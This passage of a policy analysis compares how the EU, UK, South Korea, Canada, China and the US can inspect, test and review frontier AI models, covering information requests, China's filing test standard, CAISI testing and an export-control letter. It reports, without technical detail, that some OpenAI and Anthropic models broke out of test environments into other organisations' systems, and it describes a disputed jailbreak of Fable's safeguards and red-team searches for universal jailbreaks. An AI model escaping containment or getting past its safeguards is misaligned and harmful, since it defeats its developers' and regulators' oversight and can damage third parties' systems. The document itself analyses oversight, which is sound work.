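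Under a 2019 regulation written for goods such as toys and machinery, national market surveillance authorities can also make unannounced inspections, enter business premises, buy samples under a false identity and take products apart to see how they work. The AI Act lets them carry out these inspections and test the samples remotely where suitable.

For high-risk AI, the Act also gives these authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. A national inspector who suspects that a CV-sorting program is biased must therefore try those checks before demanding the code. The Commission does not have to do so when it investigates systemic risk in a frontier model.

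Geography limits all of these entry powers. Most frontier developers do their research in the United States, where EU officials have no right to search offices. Inspectors visiting a European sales office might find some emails but probably not the test environment. But the duties to answer questions and provide access apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For American developers, Article 92 is therefore probably more useful to the Commission than a power of entry would be. Entry would matter more for a European developer such as Mistral.

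### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

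Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company that answers a "simple" request for information falsely, but it cannot fine one that ignores the request until it has followed up with a binding decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission repeats an unanswered request before the company risks a fine for not answering.

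Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, while others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The questions covered these subjects:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including the physical protection of their infrastructure;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the safety recommendations they receive;
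- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission was asking developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

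A request for information can't settle that question on its own. A developer can describe its environment and explain why it believes the environment will contain its models, but OpenAI presumably believed the same before its models escaped. To check the answer, somebody has to examine the configuration or try to break out. Article 92 would permit both if the research exemption doesn't apply.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

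Under the implementing regulation, the Commission imposes fines through formal proceedings, but opening them would not give it any new way to gather evidence. It can use its investigative powers beforehand, so it could have asked for access to the models in August. It may have held back because written answers are much easier to obtain, or because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers research and testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies contest that, they may well do so first when the Commission requests access, long before any fine.

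### The United Kingdom: assessment notices and compulsory reports

The UK has no general AI law, but its data protection regulator has stronger powers than the Commission has over models. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can serve an assessment notice on an organisation to check whether it handles personal data lawfully. The notice can require the organisation to admit officials to its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain what they find and let them watch the processing. It can also require the organisation to make willing staff available for interview. If the organisation refuses, the regulator can ask a judge for a warrant.

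The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the regulator two more powers. It can summon a person to answer questions if it suspects a breach, subject to protections against self-incrimination. It can also require an organisation to commission a report on a specified matter. The organisation pays for the report and nominates someone to write it, and the regulator approves the nominee or, if it finds them unsuitable, appoints someone else. UK financial regulators have long used similar reports by "skilled persons" to investigate banks.

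This is a useful compromise for a regulator without enough technical staff. The regulator sets the question and can reject an expert who seems too friendly to the organisation. But the organisation still suggests the expert first and pays the bill, so some of the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat remains. The regulator could easily correct that by drawing the expert from its own list.

These powers cover only personal data. Officials could use an assessment notice to enter a developer's office and check how it handles users' chats, but not to find out whether its model can attack a power grid. In practice, the regulator often relies on companies' consent. In 2024 it reported on voluntary audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, and made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, such as a particular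 sex or race.

### South Korea: entry after a complaint

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the Ministry of Science and ICT conduct a "fact-finding investigation" if it suspects a breach of the main duties on transparency, safety or high-impact AI, or receives a complaint about one. The ministry can demand materials or send officials to enter the company's offices and examine its books, documents and other items. Unlike the EU's rules on AI models, the Act includes a power of entry, but it has no detailed rules on access to weights or code.

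The penalty behind this power is weak, so a company with something serious to hide might reasonably refuse to let investigators in. The Act provides for fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but only for failing to tell users about certain AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one, or disobeying a corrective order, not for refusing an investigation. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

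### Canada: an audit at the company's expense

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a government bill introduced in June 2022, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It would have let a minister order an audit if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the Act's rules. The minister could have told the company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. Either way, the company would have had to pay for the audit and give the minister the report. It would also have had to give an independent auditor any records and help the auditor reasonably needed.

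Such a power costs the state very little and could work well for a narrow factual question, such as whether a company had kept the required records. It would be much less reliable for a serious incident. The bill required auditors to have certain qualifications, but the company could choose among them or audit itself, and a self-audit offered no independence. The bill also gave officials no right to enter the premises and check the auditor's work. The minister needed grounds for suspicion before ordering an audit, so could not have ordered random checks.

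| Law | Documents | Model, code or data | Staff interviews | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, including weights and source code | No express power | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (national authorities) | Yes | Training data; source code as a last resort | No express power | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Databases and algorithms | By consent, or during an inspection | Yes |
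| UK data protection law | Yes | Equipment and processing of personal data | Volunteers, or compulsory on suspicion | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No express power over the model | No express power | Yes, on suspicion or complaint |
| Canada's lapsed bill | Yes | Whatever an independent auditor reasonably needs | No express power | No |

The EU's rules for models are unusual in giving officials a way to access the weights but no power to interview the engineers who trained them. Adding that power would be a modest change, since interviews expose fewer trade secrets than weights do and cost far less than an evaluation. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but it can't summon employees who don't come forward on their own.

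### Evidence that no longer exists

All of these powers fail if the evidence no longer exists. Once a notice arrives, UK law makes it a crime to destroy or falsify information to keep it from the regulator. The EU's implementing regulation has no equivalent order to preserve evidence. A company that deleted logs after a request might be fined for an incomplete answer, but the regulator would still not have the logs.

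Even the UK rule starts too late for many AI incidents, because a developer may keep detailed test logs for only a few weeks and may not notice a problem until after that. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed the fourth break-in. If a routine clean-up had deleted the transcripts, no later notice, interview or search could have recovered them. A duty to keep test logs for a fixed period, such as two years, would have to apply before anyone suspects a problem.

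## Government review before release: China's registration system

A regulator has less need to demand evidence if developers must hand it over before launch. In China, a company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and let officials test it before offering it to the public.

### Which services have to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, known in English as the Interim Measures, in July 2023. The measures are based on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, among others. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

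Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules don't define that phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including image generators and models that customers reach through an API. The requirement doesn't depend on training compute or revenue, so a start-up has to file for a public chatbot, but a developer doesn't have to file for a frontier model it uses only internally.

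A company that trains or fine-tunes its own model needs a full filing, while one whose app calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a lighter registration with the local CAC office.

### The older duty for recommendation algorithms

Since March 2022, companies have also had to file recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next clip in a video app. They have ten working days after the service starts to file, so the requirement can't delay a launch. In spring 2024 interviews for Bit Wise's article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Chinese lawyers described the filing as largely a formality. Later rules extended the duty to AI-generated media, and by November 2025 the algorithm register had 5,822 entries, nearly 88% of them for generative AI. Most of the registered algorithms did not go through the stricter review of generative AI services.

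The stricter review has little basis in law. Article 17 refers to the 2022 rules for the filing procedure, and those rules, read literally, would let a company file after launch. The CAC nevertheless created a second process that combines online paperwork, consultations and testing, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for it. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise. A European or American agency that tested models without clearer legal authority would probably be sued, so a country that wants to copy the review should write the testing power into a statute.

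### How officials review a service

The process has roughly four steps:

1. The developer tests its own service and writes a security self-assessment. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. It gives the provincial CAC office accounts for trying out the unreleased service. This is black-box access.
3. If officials dislike the results, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
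4. The provincial office sends the filing up to the national CAC, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide for companies. The CAC then publishes the service's name and filing number.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests or only forward documents, and some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations. The procedures were changing from month to month.

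Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that lawyers had observed many firms merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety and security. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better, since officials can keep a service offline. But they don't formally reject anyone, so a developer that falls short tries again, and one stuck for months may have no decision to appeal.

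Once a filing is complete, the company can offer the service to the public, and other companies can build on the model with only a local registration. Apps must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Some app stores refuse new listings without an algorithm registration number, which helps enforce the system with very little work by the regulator. Large foreign companies need approval too. Apple obtained it for its Apple Intelligence features only in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as reported partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*).

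### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Interim Measures are still in force, but the rules around them have grown:

- Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes.
- Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that it now covers AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, which gives AI regulation a firmer footing in national law.
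- A national test standard took effect in November 2025.
- In July 2026, the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on phones, and new rules on human-like AI services took effect, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

China's government has had a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan since 2023, but the country still hasn't passed one. In July 2026, the state planning agency called for faster work on it.

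### The test standard

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded a technical document from February 2024 called TC260-003. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The organisations that drafted the standard included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

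The standard lists 31 risks and describes three banks of test questions, which the developer should update at least once a month:

- At least 2,000 questions test whether the service generates prohibited content. They include at least 50 on each of 17 political, social and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14.
- At least 500 questions are ones the service should refuse.
- At least 500 are ones it should answer. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

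Assessors then draw random samples from each bank. For the first bank, people check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The samples from the other two banks must each contain at least 300 questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

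Before collecting training data, the developer must sample each source, such as a website, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer repeats the check after collection and filters all the data before training. Assessors then review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

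Only the 90% mark and the 5% limit on sources are in the main text. The question banks, samples and other pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Pi and colleagues still call the standard a de facto benchmark for filing, so developers would be unwise to ignore the appendix.

### A service that passes and one that fails

Suppose two companies submit text chatbots whose paperwork is in order.

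| Check | Required | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers checked by people | At least 900 acceptable | 934 | 961 |
| 1,000 answers checked by software | At least 900 acceptable | 947 | 968 |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 refused | 288 | 297 |
| 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 refused | 12 | 27 |
| 4,000 training items read by people | At least 3,840 acceptable | 3,872 | 3,904 |
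| 10% of training data checked by software | At least 98% acceptable | 98.5% | 98.9% |

Service A passes. Service B does better on five of the six checks but fails because it refuses 9% of the questions it should answer. Its developer has probably made the filter so broad that it blocks harmless questions about Chinese history along with the forbidden ones. The developer would have to loosen the filter, confirm that the other scores still pass, and test again.

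This feature of the standard is sensible, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It also means that a company can't simply have its chatbot stay silent on politics, because the chatbot has to answer many questions about China's system and history without producing prohibited content.

Each pass mark is an average over many subjects, so a service could pass while failing every question on one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those, and a service could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch this either. If its bank of 500 questions contains the minimum 20 on separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12, and a service that wrongly answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the sample. Officials would presumably notice such a failure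 in their own tests. A country that borrowed the method for more dangerous subjects should set a separate pass mark for each one.

The developer also builds the question banks for its self-assessment, and easy questions will raise its score. The officials' own testing is therefore an important safeguard, but they do not publish their questions.

### How many services, and how long review takes

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted about 50 full filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from about 37 a month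 in 2025.

Review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that deploys an existing one, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filing records. Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

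The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a pass rate from these totals. The totals are also hard to interpret because local governments pay companies to file. Qian found that one Shanghai district had raised its reward to as much as 5 million yuan (about $715,000), and some companies may be filing models mainly for the money.

### What the review screens for

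The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values". This includes content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity, as well as content that promotes terrorism, violence or pornography. The second group is discrimination. The remaining groups cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy and reputation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

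In practice, the regulator appears to focus mostly on political content, although the minimum for the first, political group of questions (400 of the 2,000) is lower than the minimum for discrimination (450). Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control was the regulator's main concern, and Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* identifies control of information as the government's top priority. CSET judged that a 2024 draft of the standard was mainly aimed at content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

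The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with building weapons or hacking, or a model escaping its developer's control. The entries on national security and physical harm could cover a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb, but the tests assess a service's written answers to questions, not what the model could do with tools and several hours to work. The standard also has some broader security requirements, such as inspecting models for hidden backdoors and auditing the code they depend on, but it suggests checking these mostly by reading the developer's records.

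### Whether this shows that state review can work at scale

China's experience suggests that a government can review AI products before release without freezing the market. Chinese officials accepted nearly 500 services in ten months, while the country's developers kept releasing competitive models. The system has published pass marks, and officials can try a service while its developer is still eager for their approval. The lighter registration also saves effort, because hundreds of apps can rely on one review of the underlying model. A government that covered only frontier developers would have far fewer systems to examine.

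But Chinese reviewers have an easier job than safety auditors. A trained reader can often tell within a minute whether an answer is politically unacceptable, while specialists need weeks or months to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most limited audit would cost $300,000 or more, so 1,245 of them would cost over $370 million. The CAC has struggled even with content review. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that it could not easily keep up with the volume of filings, and Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the technical material they receive. Filing also doesn't catch everything. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products.

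The system is therefore good evidence that a state can require its approval before public launch and that companies will accept a delay of a few months, but weak evidence that officials can find dangerous capabilities that quickly, because they have mostly been looking for other problems.

The system has two gaps that would matter a great deal if the goal were to prevent catastrophes. The register tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, and Qian found that it generally doesn't show new versions. Officials may discuss new versions with developers privately, but the standard only calls for developers to repeat their in-house assessment after an important update. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so the tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would not have required a filing in China.

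## Testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

American and British officials also test AI models before release. Developers take part by agreement, and no law in either country requires them to submit a model. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and critics now argue that the US testing programme is not voluntary in practice.

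### The agreements with CAISI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so a refusal is less likely to hide a dangerous capability. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings, which few private auditors could match.

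The agreements appear to create few duties, though. NIST describes their benefits as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. Its announcement mentions no power to delay a release and no duty to publish results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided no public transparency about testing and left out other frontier developers.

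### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a new testing process. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works roughly like this:

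1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
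4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, officials can have a model for at most 30 days before the partners get it. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January. The order sets no minimum, so three days' access would also fit. It does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

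The order defines coverage by what a model can do, so a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking could qualify. This avoids the main fault of a compute threshold. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is covered, because the threshold is secret and someone has to run the tests. The benchmarks also measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

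The process is an evaluation, not a full audit. It can show that a model is able to attack a network, but the order sets no standard for judging the developer's safeguards or internal controls. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law ten days later without breaching the order, even if developers had reasonably expected otherwise.

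### A finished framework that remains unpublished

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and officials met companies the day after the announcement to review the final version. The officials did not plan to release it to anyone outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

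CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, listed basic points that were unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

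The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), a White House official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

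The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and hackers might learn from them. But it could publish the procedure, including who makes each decision, how long a review lasts and how a developer can challenge a result, without revealing any questions. China's internet regulator keeps its test questions secret, but the pass marks in the national standard are public.

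### The letter that took two models offline

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national could have access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained that day in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter itself on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

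The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger, both described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a working cyber weapon possible. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

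Anthropic replied that the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

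Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because there was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model must be withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But its comparison with other models deserved an answer, since withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from competing models.

On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, which had been in force for 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI reached that verdict after the improvement, so it does not show whether the original safeguards were adequate.

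### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and had made the case in August in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that the steps together do. It says the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access, and influences when the public can use the model, and that companies considering resistance have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

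The best example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The government says participation is voluntary, and the order supports this, since it contains no penalty for a developer that stays away. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues confirm the lack of a penalty in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, but warn that such a developer may have more trouble winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Many voluntary schemes rely on ordinary commercial pressures like these.

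OpenAI's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a purely voluntary system. It postponed a launch because officials asked, and expanded access after they agreed, much as it would have under a licensing authority. But it could have refused without breaking the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have received a letter of its own if it had refused.

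Anthropic's case also fits the argument less well than critics suggest. The company had worked with the US government for weeks before launch to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. By Sacks's account, it refused to repair or withdraw the model after someone found one. Although the testing was voluntary, the company was not free to choose whether to act on the government's view of the result.

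The terms on which the controls ended are stronger evidence of compulsion, at least for Anthropic. The letter of 30 June relied on three commitments by the company: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised access to its frontier models before release and computing power for joint research. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". As Spencer Fane notes, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

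This has some of the disadvantages of licensing without the usual safeguards. Under a licensing statute, every developer would know what it had to show and could normally ask a court to review a refusal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June decision did not go through interagency review, and the head of the export control bureau told a House committee that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

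### What existing laws could compel

In a 2024 memorandum, the Institute for Law and AI examined existing laws that might support federal oversight of frontier models, though none was written to make AI safe. They include the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers.

The Defense Production Act is best suited to gathering evidence. It lets the president require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books and premises when needed to carry out the act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. In 2023, President Biden used it to issue an order requiring developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

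On paper, these powers go further than the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which include no right of entry. But they would only let officials collect information, not set a safety standard or forbid the release of a model that failed it. A developer might also argue that requiring regular safety reports about a commercial chatbot goes well beyond studying the defence industry. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so they would be an unreliable basis for a permanent audit regime.

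Export controls can stop a transfer, but how far they reach depends on what exactly the developer is transferring:

- **Weights.** This is the clearest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A control on weights would therefore cover many of a developer's own researchers, including some of the people needed to fix a security problem.
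- **Answers.** The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's answers if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the June letter named whole models, not dangerous answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help to develop.
- **Remote access.** Here the government's case is weakest. A customer who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau took the view that using software remotely, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

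The government might argue that remote access could slowly transfer a model's technology, because a foreign company can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, which people can read, from its object code, which a computer runs. Yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, so the mere possibility of reconstruction has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past.

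The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it required licences for foreigners everywhere. The second legal basis, a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, suits a frontier model better, but it does not settle whether a chat with the model is an export.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a court less likely to decide that question. The government could still use the same untested legal theory against another developer.

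Even if a court accepted this use of export law, it would not cover a model that only Americans could use. The letter worked as a worldwide ban because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, who can also misuse a model.

Emergency economic powers have a similar limit. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can block certain foreign transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The act covers services more readily than export rules do, and the sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials", and Legion has argued that this includes Fable. An existing emergency order on technology supply chains also helps little because it mainly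 covers imports from foreign adversaries.

| Law | What it reaches most clearly | What it does not clearly reach | Use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports, records, testimony and inspections connected with national defence | Safety standards; a ban on release | Compulsory reporting from 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Export controls | Transfer of weights to foreign nationals | Remote use of a model; use by Americans | The letter to Anthropic, in force for 18 days |
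| Emergency economic powers | Foreign transactions during a declared emergency | Domestic use; "informational materials" | Not a basis of the June letter |

Even combined, these laws would not create a sound audit regime. The government could, for example, demand a developer's test results under the Defense Production Act and then threaten export controls if it disliked them. But each law has its own purpose, no common standard connects them, and courts may resist applying old statutes to a new industry.

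### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Levi and colleagues think its role in testing models is more institutionalised than that of the US framework. In 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing by agreement can therefore produce public results if the developer and the government both want them.

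The institute also helped test Fable, spending weeks with US officials, private organisations and Anthropic's staff trying to get around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the effort took thousands of hours in total, and no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The result is useful, but the account comes from the company that was selling the model.

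The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, the institute's work still depended on developers' consent. It cannot demand access to a model, although the European Commission now can, and the UK data protection regulator's powers are not a substitute.

The June letter exposed another weakness in the British arrangement. It required a licence for access by any foreign person, with no general exception for allied governments. Read literally, it would have stopped British officials from testing Fable while the controls were in force, even if Anthropic had wanted them to. Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments is therefore a practical one for the UK. New British powers over developers would not remove the problem, because Britain could order an American company to provide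 access while the United States ordered it to refuse.

### Bills to make federal testing compulsory

The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory, is still the most direct proposal. The American AI Security Act, proposed in September 2026, would also make federal testing mandatory, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors.

The Congressional Research Service also cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. As its name suggests, the bill is about discrimination, so its evaluations would be a poor substitute for tests of hacking or weapons capabilities.

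If testing were compulsory, developers could not refuse it, but Congress would also have to decide how the results would be used. The Center for American Progress wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the restriction. These conditions would make it harder for a president to favour one company or punish another. The government could meet the disclosure requirement without revealing the classified questions by publishing its decision and a summary of the reasons.

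The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. This would fix the weakest part of the legal case for the June letter. It would also help against a foreign military that rents computing power or a model it is not allowed to buy. But if Congress passed the act alone, Commerce would have firmer authority to cut off a model and no duty to test it first or to publish the standard it had failed.

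## What follows a bad finding: corrections, fines, suspension and appeal

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 but kept the right to reimpose them without notice or a hearing. An audit law can set out in advance what officials may do about a bad finding and how the developer can contest it.

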